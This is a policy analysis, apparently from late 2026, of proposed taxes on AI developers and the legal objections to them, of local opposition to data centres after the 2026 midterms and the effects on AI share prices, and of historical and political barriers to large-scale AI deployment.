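Senator Ron Wyden's proposal could cost more. He would end several tax breaks for data centres, including the right to deduct the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase, and add a tax on their operators' revenue. A white paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) describes the plan, and Wyden expected to publish a draft bill in the autumn.

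### Who would bear the cost

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists the tax options for local, state and federal governments and who would pay each one. Data centre owners and cloud companies would pay ten of the 34, AI companies or their business customers would pay another ten, and employers would pay four taxes on automation. Few would fall directly on a developer's profits. The clearest cases are a windfall profits tax, public ownership and a higher corporate income tax rate.

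The company that pays a tax doesn't necessarily bear its cost. If every developer owes 3% on each sale and competition keeps prices close to costs, prices will rise by roughly 3%. Google charges advertisers extra to cover digital services taxes. A token tax would therefore fall largely on the businesses that buy most of OpenAI's services. Developers could pass on less of the tax if customers had an untaxed alternative, as refiners had in imported oil. Casar's bill would leave customers such an alternative, because it taxes the use of open-weight models only when a company uses them to cut workforce costs.

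A tax on electricity would reach most developers indirectly, because they rent their computing. The cloud company would pay first and then try to raise its prices. Anthropic can't cancel most of its computing contracts, so the contract terms may determine whether Anthropic or the cloud company bears the cost in the first few years.

Brookings' *Future tax policy*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, recommends taxing AI services that people consume but not AI that businesses use to produce other things. Taxing a business input pushes companies towards more expensive ways of working. Casar's tax would do this to some extent, although one of its purposes is to discourage companies from replacing workers.

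In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel criticize lawmakers for choosing a tax before deciding what it should achieve. They expect a special AI tax to slow adoption without raising enough to matter for the national debt. They would rather reform how capital is taxed in general, since AI's gains will probably go mainly to owners. Such a reform could raise money from companies that are already profitable. Ramzanali notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

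The following example uses invented numbers for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, $1 billion in profit and shares worth $500 billion. It assumes the developer can't pass any tax on to its customers.

| | 3% tax on revenue | 50% tax on profit | 50% levy on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash due this year | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | None |
| Immediate loss in the value of owners' shares | Depends on expected sales | Depends on expected profit | $250 billion |
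| Later, if revenue reaches $300 billion and profit $60 billion | $9 billion a year | $30 billion a year | Half of the company's profit, $30 billion a year |
| Later, if revenue falls to $20 billion and the company loses $10 billion | $0.6 billion a year | None | None |

The revenue tax would take more than the developer's whole profit this year, but only 15% of its profit if the company succeeded. It would therefore be hardest on weak companies and do little to limit the returns of a very successful one. The profit tax would do the opposite, but a developer could postpone it for years by spending everything it earns on the next model. The levy on shares would avoid that problem, because the Treasury would own half of whatever the spending produced.

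The levy is also the only one of the three that would cost a competitive developer's owners a lot today. They would lose half of all the profits that investors expect, including profits that competition might later take away. Investors evidently thought the bill was very unlikely to pass, since they valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion five months after Sanders introduced it. If they had given it a 2% chance, that would have reduced the company's value by about 1%, or $15 billion.

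### Legal and economic objections

The most obvious legal objection to the share levy is that it takes private property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Its supporters reply that it is a tax, and the Supreme Court does not treat taxes as takings. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, by advocates of the levy, argues that a government can collect a tax in goods instead of money. It cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

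The oyster-shell precedent is helpful but hardly decisive, because a packer's empty shells are worth much less than half of a company with its voting rights. Opponents could cite a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop that it required them to set aside. That requirement was meant to support raisin prices and was not a tax, so it is open to argument whether the ruling would apply. In *Dayton-Goose Creek*, a case about a railroad's excess profits, the Court approved a levy on income above a fair return, not on ownership.

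The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any direct tax, such as a tax on property, among the states by population. That would be unworkable for a handful of companies concentrated in California and Washington. Sanders's bill tries to avoid the problem by calling its levy an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity", but a court would have to decide whether it is one. If the levy failed as a tax and the government had to pay for the shares, the bill would cost trillions of dollars instead of raising them.

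Critics told The Center Square that the Sanders bill would drive AI companies abroad. To prevent this, the bill would still treat a developer that merged with a foreign company as American for tax purposes if its old shareholders owned more than half of the new company. The rule would also apply if managers still ran the company mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income remained there. Companies with substantial business in their new country would be exempt. But developers depend on a small number of researchers, and the rule could not stop those researchers from starting their next company in London or Toronto.

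According to Leddy, the Tax Foundation, which favours low taxes, warned that Wyden's plan would push new data centres overseas and said that taxing profits would be better. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute worries about policies that block data centres, but he thinks companies would build them in the United States without their present subsidies. If he is right, Congress could at least end the subsidies without losing much investment.

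The objection that a revenue tax would hit companies that lose money is weaker at the proposed rates. OpenAI took in about $10 billion and lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 3% tax on that revenue would have increased its loss by $0.3 billion, or less than 3%. The objection would matter more if competition reduced developers' margins to 1%, since the tax would then exceed their entire profit and they would have to raise prices or close.

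### Can an owner regulate?

A government that owned half of every AI company would profit from fast growth, which might make it reluctant to stop a dangerous product. Suppose the fund were worth $7 trillion and a delay for safety reasons cut the companies' value by 10%. The annual payment would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 a person. The president who ordered the delay would have to explain this to voters, whether or not the delay was justified.

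The federal government has faced similar conflicts of interest before. When it ran the telephone system in 1918–19, it had promised to cover any losses, and it approved the higher charges that AT&T had long wanted. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted commercial nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it could not do both properly, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and moved safety regulation to a separate agency.

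Sanders replies that public shares would give people the power to slow AI down. An independent commission of seven members would vote the shares and appoint directors, with public safety among its goals. The bill would let those directors put the goals ahead of the company's financial interests and protect them from lawsuits for doing so. The American Action Forum objects that the directors might use this power, which it thinks would hold back innovation. Other critics fear that public owners would not slow AI enough.

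The federal government also has a financial interest in AI profits without owning any shares, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. This tax gives it no votes. A 50% stake would make its financial interest larger, and much more visible if the stake paid for a cheque to every household. A separate safety agency with its own powers would limit the conflict between this interest and safety regulation, as one did for nuclear power.

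A fund that owned half of every developer should also care less than private investors about which one wins, and it could ask all of them to slow down together. But the bill forbids the commission from voting its shares in rival companies in any way that coordinates how they compete, and an agreed delay to a new model would probably count. The commission could still slow a single company, but that company's rivals would then get ahead. Without an explicit exception for safety measures, the rule would deprive the fund of what may be its best opportunity to make AI safer.

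### Nationalisation or control without ownership

Full public ownership would go further than Sanders's bill. Its supporters argue that if advanced AI could be used as a weapon, private companies should not decide who gets it, just as they could not own nuclear reactors from 1946 to 1954. A single government project might also be easier to protect from spies and would not have to release a model early to beat a competitor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that no start-up could safely handle superintelligent AI, and predicted a government-led project by 2027 or 2028.

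Aschenbrenner expected the project to look more like the Pentagon's relationship with contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which remain privately owned, than a government seizure of the companies. This kind of control seems more likely than nationalisation, partly because of cost. At its November offer price, Anthropic alone would cost $1.5 trillion, more than a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. Many of its staff could also resign, leaving the government with models it would struggle to improve.

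The law also makes a sudden takeover difficult. When President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Presidents can get more limited control more easily. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets them require companies to put government orders first. In 2025 the Trump administration obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of its sale to a Japanese company. The share carries no right to profits, but it lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad.

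Nationalisation with compensation would pay a developer's owners roughly the market price but end their chance of larger profits. Government control without ownership would leave them the profits, minus the cost of meeting the government's demands. That cost was sometimes low in wartime, since the railroads and AT&T received guaranteed payments while the government ran them. It could be much higher for a developer if the government stopped it from selling its best model to anyone else.

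## Data centre opposition, the 2026 midterms and AI share prices

No bill to tax AI companies had become law by early December 2026, but towns and states were already blocking the data centres that developers depend on. They don't need Congress to do this, because a data centre needs land, water, a grid connection and usually a local permit. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against data centres, won both houses of Congress. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%. It is unclear how much of that fall the election caused, because AI shares were already dropping for other reasons.

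### Why data centres became the target

Much of the anger is about electricity bills. When a power company builds new lines and substations for a data centre, it adds them to its capital base, and regulators often let it recover the cost from all its customers, much as they did with Bell. Suppose the new equipment costs $1 billion and the company is allowed to charge $110 million a year for it. If the data centre pays 38% of that, the other customers pay about $68 million, or $68 a year each if there are a million of them.

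Cornell researchers estimate that data centre operators pay 38% of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth, according to Gioino (2026), *Voters want relief from rising power bills*. Gioino also cites a Bloomberg analysis in which wholesale electricity prices near some data centres rose by as much as 267% in five years, though the wholesale price is only part of a household's bill.

Water matters more in dry places such as Texas, where Clayton Tucker, elected agriculture commissioner in November, said that ranchers everywhere he went feared for their shrinking supplies. In Harwood, North Dakota, the city council rezoned 320 acres of farmland in 2025 for a data centre that Applied Digital wanted to build. Residents complained about noise, air quality and traffic as well as water and electricity, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood,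 2026).

The benefits to a town can seem small compared with these drawbacks. Building a data centre employs many people for a year or two, but running one takes few staff relative to the money invested, and states and towns often waive taxes to attract data centres. Construction unions are among the industry's main supporters because their members get the temporary jobs.

Stigler expected small groups with a lot at stake to organise, and he mostly had producers in mind. In data centre disputes, the small group is local residents. Millions of people who use AI gain a little from each new data centre, but they don't know or care which town it is in. People who dislike AI for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs, can't vote on whether a company trains a model, but they may be able to vote on a data centre.

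In a Gallup poll from the spring of 2026, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear plant. The comparison is more informative than the 71% alone because people object to most large projects near their homes. The opposition was already blocking some construction by then, though the largest cloud companies could still absorb the cost.

### The elections of 3 November

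Democrats took control of Congress and won at least five governorships from Republicans, in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa, several of which have many data centres. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one, according to the Associated Press's *AI data centres took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

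The Associated Press also found that data centres were not among the top issues for most voters. *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) cites an exit poll, reported by Time, in which 56% of voters called data centres a "major" factor in their vote for Congress. Both findings can be true, because a voter who cares most about the cost of living may still call data centres a major factor, especially one who blames them for a high power bill.

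The effect of data centre opposition on the congressional results is hard to isolate. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were AI "boosters". To judge whether that hurt them, we would need to know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too. Democrats also gained ground almost everywhere, including a net 262 state legislative seats, so many of these members would probably have lost anyway.

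The local ballot measures are better evidence because they were specifically about data centres. Bonatesta (2026) counts 41 of them in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

| What voters decided | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, for instance on large data centres only | 12 |
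| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules | 2 |
| Required a public vote on large projects | 2 |
| Required financial guarantees from developers that want tax breaks | 1 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Refused to rezone or open land for data centres | 5 |
| Rejected the terms of a negotiation with a data centre company | 1 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
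| Rejected stricter reviews of large projects | 1 |

Voters passed 27 restrictive measures and defeated 13 that would have favoured data centres, though some reports wrongly said that 40 restrictive measures had passed. The exception was Harwood, which voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large projects. The proposal would not have affected the Applied Digital site, and the mayor, who opposed the proposal, disputes that it was a simple vote on data centres.

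The figure of 40 out of 41 overstates how hostile the country is, because places vote on data centres where someone has forced a vote, and 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's view that voters were only "demanding better terms", such as guarantees and temporary pauses. That fits some of the measures, but 17 of the 27 that passed were full or partial bans.

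Voters had also favoured limits in all six measures earlier in the year. On 1 December the industry won two votes. In one, Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed its local government to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Construction had already begun, and the vote concerned only the financing. After these votes, voters had favoured limits in 46 of the year's 49 measures, with two more local votes due later in December.

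### What states and towns can do

A moratorium is the simplest restriction. Governors of both parties used pauses even before the election. New York's Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, froze permits for the largest data centres for up to a year, and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, halted new grid connections until the state completed an audit. A low size threshold can make a pause much stricter than it sounds. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that Hollis, Maine, planned an 8 December vote on a 180-day moratorium, and that its officials had cut the minimum size of data centre covered from 25,000 square feet to 2,500, about the size of a large house.

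Zoning can stop a project for good. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, for example, refused to rezone four residential sites for industrial use. A ban proposed in Mandan, North Dakota, would cover developments that need 25 megawatts or more of electricity.

States can also allow data centres but charge them more. In 2025, Ohio's utility regulator approved a tariff for the power company AEP Ohio that requires large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This protects other customers if a data centre company changes its plans after the utility has built the lines.

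Ending a sales tax exemption can cost even more. If a data centre contains $6 billion of chips and other equipment, a 6% sales tax would add $360 million. The owner would pay the tax again whenever it replaced the chips, which wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

Moratoria and zoning mostly affect projects that haven't started, while higher electricity tariffs and the loss of a tax exemption can also affect existing data centres. Under Vernon's theory, owners of existing sites are more exposed, but a state that sharply raised charges on them would discourage new investment, as happened in the Granger states. The states with the most data centres also have the most construction jobs to lose.

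Politico, which Mathis quotes, wrote that the election results were unlikely to stop the spread of data centres but likely to make them more expensive. Companies can also move to friendlier states. President Trump can veto any federal limit, although Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, backed a national moratorium on 11 November.

### Who gains when computing is scarce

For a developer that is using all its computing capacity, a refused permit means lost sales. In the second quarter, Anthropic brought in about two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, losing $1 billion of planned computing would reduce its revenue by about $2 billion and its margin by about $1 billion. It might also have to choose between serving customers and training its next model, which would shorten its lead over competitors.

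Estimates of how much data centre capacity the opposition might remove vary. Analysts at UBS thought construction pauses could put about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Dan Ives, an analyst usually optimistic about technology shares, expected companies to drop at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States and thought up to 20% could face a much longer approval process. He still expected the largest technology companies to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. Both estimates are quick forecasts from the days around the sell-off, and they describe projects that might be lost, not ones that companies had cancelled.

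A shortage can also raise the profits of companies that already have capacity. Suppose two developers each plan to sell 50 units of computing at $1 a unit. Developer A has built all of its capacity, but B still needs permits for 10 units and doesn't get them. Total supply falls from 100 to 90 units, so the price rises. The table shows revenue if customers buy 0.8% less for each 1% increase in price, and if they buy 2% less.

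| | No refusal | Customers buy 0.8% less per 1% | Customers buy 2% less per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | $1.00 | $1.14 | $1.05 |
| Revenue of A | $50 | $57 | $53 |
| Revenue of B | $50 | $46 | $42 |
| Total revenue | $100 | $103 | $95 |

In both cases A gains and B loses, even though the refusal came from people who were hostile to the whole industry. If customers don't cut back much, the industry as a whole takes in more money by selling less, as the railroad cartels tried to do with their pools. A moratorium could therefore help an established developer by keeping out rivals, as state commissions did for AT&T.

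Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing, so a cloud company could take part of A's gain by raising its prices when a contract came up for renewal. Anthropic's long contracts would protect it for some years if they fix the price. A shortage would give customers another reason to switch to smaller, cheaper models. The shortage might not last, because companies can build in other countries. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said the day after the election that all the hyperscalers (the few very large cloud and internet companies) were considering whether to build outside the United States.

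### Share prices from 3 to 6 November

News reports at the time mainly blamed the election for the sell-off. For instance, *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026) linked it to Democratic victories and the future of data centres. The daily changes in the table come from closing prices in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks trade mixed as chips rebound* (2026), EconoTimes' *Dow Rallies 3% After Democrats Secure Majorities in Congress* (2026) and Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Adds 264 Points as Tech Stocks Rebound*, with some worked out from the next day's figures. The 5.5% is from The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026).

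| Date | News | Nasdaq | S&P 500 | Dow Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November | Voting; chip shares recover | +0.8% | +0.4% | −0.4% |
| 4 November | Democrats win Congress; oil price falls sharply | +1.4% | +1.6% | +3.0% |
| 5 November | Investors worry about limits on data centres | −5.5% | −4.4% | −3.4% |
| 6 November | Strong employment figures | +1.1% | +0.3% | −0.5% |
| Total after election day | | −3.1% | −2.5% | −1.0% |

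The Nasdaq fell 3.1% in the three days after the vote, only 0.6 percentage points more than the S&P 500. But the S&P 500 is a poor benchmark here because the same AI companies make up a large part of it.

Individual shares show a clearer pattern. During trading on 5 November, Nvidia fell 9% and its rival AMD 15%. CoreWeave and Nebius, "neoclouds" that borrow heavily to build data centres and rent out computing power, fell 12% and 15%. Amazon lost 2.5%, and Alphabet and Microsoft about 2% each, which was less than the market as a whole. Investors seem to have expected limits on construction to do far more harm to companies that supply or depend on new data centres than to those that already own a lot of capacity. This fits the example of developers A and B. However, the largest companies also have other businesses, which may have limited their losses, and Alphabet's shares had already fallen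 a long way the week before.

The timing is puzzling, because investors knew on Wednesday morning that Democrats had won, yet the market rose that day and fell on Thursday. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, describes the fall as a delayed reaction to fears that new governors would pause data centres. But shares in data centre developers, which are the most exposed to permits, had already fallen on Wednesday, while technology shares in general and almost everything else rose. CoreWeave lost about 10% that day, going by Oreskovic's figures. This is probably the best evidence that the election itself hurt some owners.

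The broader market's rise on Wednesday had other causes too. Brent crude oil fell from about $104 a barrel on election day to below $95, according to PBS News' *U.S. stocks surge, and the Dow soars 1,500 points* (2026). Investors were also relieved that the election's uncertainty was over.

### Other reasons why AI shares fell

AI shares had been falling for weeks before the vote. The Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October and was about 8% below that record on election day. By 5 November it was 12% below the record, so about two-thirds of the decline came before anyone knew the results.

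Company results unrelated to permits explain much of the earlier fall. In the last week of October, Alphabet's shares dropped 13% in a day after growth in search advertising slowed, and Amazon reported a plunge in the cash left after its investments. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reports that Intel's shares then fell 29% in a day because the company expected weak sales of personal computers. *Intel's woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap* (Tom's Hardware) shows how far the losses spread among chip companies.

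Financing was another worry, because interest rates had risen since late summer and neoclouds were especially exposed through their debts. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on 5 November. There were also reports that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some neocloud projects and planned to use fewer neoclouds. A fall in CoreWeave's shares could therefore reflect fewer permits, more expensive loans or the loss of a customer. These problems can also make each other worse. For example, a lender will charge more for a loan if it thinks a town may block the data centre.

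The size of the fall also suggests that investors were worried about more than a delay. A chip company worth 25 times its annual profit would lose about 1% of its value if permit refusals cost it 30% of one year's profit and sales then recovered. Nvidia fell 9%, so investors must have expected a much longer slowdown or been reacting to something else as well.

Prices then partly recovered. On 13 November the S&P 500 closed within 0.1% of its election-day level and the Nasdaq less than 1% below, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026). But chip shares were falling again. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the day before, and one fund manager thought this would end Nvidia's financing of its customers. AMD fell almost 9% on 13 November, and Cisco fell 6% after a disappointing forecast. Traders put the chance of a December interest rate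 rise at 87%, up from 77% a week earlier.

AI shares fell again on 19 November on worries that the boom might be over, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), before rallying in the last week of the month. The main index of chip shares lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December to 24,187, according to Xinhua, which left it 4.7% below its election-day close. Huang had returned to Nvidia by then, and no state had passed a new law that would explain the drop.

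Anthropic's shares began trading about two weeks after the election, so they had no pre-election price for comparison. Investors who knew the results valued the company at $1.5 trillion. They evidently did not think opposition to data centres would ruin it, although they might have paid more without that opposition.

### What a proper event study would need

A better study would calculate abnormal returns. If chip shares usually move 2% for each 1% move in the S&P 500, the S&P's 4.4% fall on 5 November would predict an 8.8% fall in chip shares. The main chip index fell 11.2% at its lowest point that day, which would leave an abnormal return of only about −2.4%. But if worries about AI drove the whole market down, this calculation would hide part of the effect. A benchmark of companies with little connection to AI would avoid that problem.

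The study would also need to allow for what investors already expected. Betting markets could show how the Democrats' chances changed during election night, separately for Congress and for each governorship.

The best comparison, as in the McKinley study, would be between companies that planned to build in Texas, Ohio or Georgia and similar companies that planned to build where the governor's party did not change. High interest rates and doubts about AI profits should affect both groups, so any extra loss in the first group would more likely come from the election. This needs a list of planned sites and their owners as of early November, and enough companies with traded shares to tell a loss of a few per cent from ordinary price movements, which were unusually large that autumn.

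## Political limits on large-scale deployment of AI

Local votes can make computing scarcer and more expensive, but they don't restrict how companies use AI. A government could also restrict the use itself, for example by forbidding AI to prescribe medicine or by refusing to let a developer release a model. A 3% tax on an AI service transfers money to the Treasury while most people keep using the service, whereas a ban destroys the service's value to everyone, including the large share that users now keep. The biggest loss of this kind would come from preventing transformative deployment, the use of AI on a scale that changes the whole economy, for instance by automating much of paid work.

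### Who has the power and the motive to block a technology

*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that groups block a new technology when they hold political power and expect the technology to cost them that power. The paper raises two problems with explaining resistance by lost income. People who lose income often lack the power to block a technology, like the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines and failed to stop their spread. And a group strong enough to block a technology could usually make more money by allowing it and taxing it.

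In their model, a monopolist also controls the government, and a rival arrives with a better technology. The monopolist keeps power with probability $q$ if it blocks the rival and $s$ if it doesn't, where $s$ is no larger than $q$. Blocking pays if

$$(q - s)\,T + \Pi - sR > C.$$

Here $T$ is what the ruler can collect from citizens by staying in power, $\Pi$ is its old monopoly profit, $R$ is the tax it could collect from the rival, and $C$ is the cost of blocking. In an invented example, $T$ is 100, $\Pi$ is 20, $R$ is 50 and $C$ is 10. If the ruler is sure of staying in power either way, the left side is 20 − 50 = −30, which is less than $C$, so it lets the rival in. If its chance of survival is 90% when it blocks and 40% when it doesn't, the left side is 50 + 20 − 20 = 50, which is more than $C$, so it blocks. The monopoly profit it would lose by letting the rival in is the same in both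 cases.

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why railways spread unevenly. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856 km, while the much larger Russian empire had 501 km and the Habsburg empire 1,357 km. Landowners everywhere stood to lose from industry. In Britain and Germany they expected to keep their political influence and did not resist, but the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary feared that railways would bring revolution. The comparison covers only four countries, and Acemoglu and Robinson call it speculative to explain why the threat to elites' power differed between them as they do. Russia was also poorer, which would have slowed its railways under any government.

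### How much lobbying slows a technology

In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (2006 draft, published in 2009), Comin and Hobijn looked for the same kind of resistance in far more data. They followed 20 technologies, from steam ships to mobile phones, in 23 rich countries between 1788 and 2001. Nobody has good records of lobbying over two centuries, so they inferred its effect.

They reasoned that producers of an old technology will lobby against a new one only if the two are close competitors. Bessemer's process made five tons of steel in half an hour, while the older method took two weeks to make 50 pounds, so no regulation could have saved the older method. Telephones were a smaller improvement on telegraphs, which made the two closer competitors. Lobbying should also work better where politicians can easily favour a company, as under military rule or weak courts. If these conditions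 slowed technologies with close competitors more than others, lobbying would be a likely reason, because a general cause of backwardness, such as poverty, should slow both.

The data fitted this prediction. Democracy and effective courts sped up technologies with close competitors more than other technologies, while military rule and legislatures with few constraints held them back more. The result for courts disappeared in some of the stricter tests. In one version of the analysis that used only changes within each country over time, the effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half and were no longer statistically significant.

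Comin and Hobijn estimate that lobbying explains about half of the variation in how far these technologies had spread. In the draft, they get this figure by comparing a "dispersion" of 0.46 with a variance of 0.9. If the 0.46 is a standard deviation, the share would be closer to a quarter.

Historical case studies show that politics can delay the adoption of new technology. In nineteenth-century China, boat owners and officials who profited from canal transport opposed railways, and opponents withheld permits and blew up bridges. China had only 829 km of track by 1899, a length Spain had reached 45 years earlier. In Japan, telephone ownership had just caught up with France when the military took control in 1932. The government then restricted foreign investment, partly at the request of domestic manufacturers, and Japan did not close the gap again until 1960.

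All 20 technologies in Comin and Hobijn's data eventually spread, and their model assumes that barriers only delay a technology. The data therefore can't show how often politics stops one for good. The data leave out technologies that never reached the scale people expected, such as nuclear power.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In the early 1970s, American government forecasters expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but it had 104. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation but frightened the public. Regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, then required expensive changes to plants under construction.

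The accident can't explain most of the shortfall, because the boom had already ended. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only a handful a year from 1975, and later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1974. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year. At that rate it would have been six times as high in 2000 as in 1973, but it only doubled. If demand were a third as large as expected, a forecast of 1,000 reactors would fall to a little over 300. By this rough calculation, slower demand accounts for about three-quarters of the missing reactors, and cost and politics together account for the rest.

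The effects of cost and politics on nuclear power are hard to separate. The Congressional Budget Office found that the 75 US reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times their original estimates on average. Some of the increase came from poor management and high interest rates, and some from safety rules that changed during construction. Costs were already climbing before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which made the problem worse.

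In a few places, politics clearly stopped a nuclear plant. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island cost about $6 billion, but the county government refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the plant never operated commercially. France, which had a state-owned utility and gave local opponents much less power to block plants, built more than 50 reactors that now supply most of its electricity.

Nuclear power also had close competitors in coal and gas. Utilities could sell the same electricity from those plants, so even moderate extra costs were enough to end new reactor orders. Moderate extra costs could also block AI where it is only slightly cheaper than the people it would replace, but where it is ten times cheaper, political opponents would need an outright ban or something close to one to stop it. AI has also been getting cheaper, whereas reactors became more expensive as companies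 built more of them.

### Who could lose from AI, and who would defend it

Office workers are the largest group with something to fear from AI. A study by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

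The researchers name AI only as a possible cause. Their caution seems right, because the decline began five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies had reorganised work around it. Heavy hiring in 2021 and 2022 and the later rise in interest rates may also have contributed. Confidence in the 1.5 million figure depends on how far one trusts the earlier trend.

According to the study, the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which probably weakens the political reaction for now. A laid-off worker knows which employer to blame and may have a union, while a graduate whose applications go unanswered doesn't know which employer to blame and has no union. In Comin and Hobijn's model, producers who use the old technology need concentrated profits to pay for lobbying. Tens of millions of office workers have no such profits, but they can vote without organising a lobby.

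Licensed professions are better placed to resist AI deployment. Doctors, lawyers and pharmacists are fewer in number, have strong associations, and already benefit from laws that stop unlicensed people from doing their work. For example, existing law reserves prescribing for licensed people, so AI companies have to persuade a state to make an exception before AI can prescribe.

Utah has begun to make such exceptions. AI from Nolla Health may now issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines. Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and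 then checks a weekly sample.

This arrangement lets officials stop early if something goes wrong, and it produces evidence that other states could use. It also shows how slowly a profession might open to AI. Acne creams are among the least dangerous prescriptions, and each riskier type of drug could need its own pilot in each of the 50 states. Even if a series of one-year pilots succeeded, doctors could still do most of the prescribing for a decade.

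Local communities can already delay construction by banning data centres, although users elsewhere would hardly notice most of these bans. Users are AI's largest group of potential defenders, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. But choice experiments by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that many users would not fight hard for AI. Businesses that have rebuilt their work around AI have more to lose and are used to lobbying. The government also has more to lose if its armed forces and intelligence agencies depend on the same models.

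Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests that politicians may also oppose AI. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which a few AI companies control much of the world's cognitive labour and can punish a country by cutting off its access. Officials who expected this would be political losers in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense, with both the power to block AI and a motive to do so. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, considers the scenario an unlikely extreme, but if officials came to believe it, they would have a stronger reason to restrict AI than job losses would give them.

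### Bills that would control the release of models

The American government already influences when developers release models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. By 8 July the Trump administration had cleared a broad launch. The official framework for reviewing models before release is voluntary, and five Democratic senators complained in August that its standards were opaque, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

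*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
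| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | A licence for each advanced model | Federal safety standards |
| Other powers | | | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for unintended harm to third parties |

None of the proposals was law on 4 December, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even in the new Democratic Congress, overriding a veto by President Trump would require a two-thirds vote in both houses.

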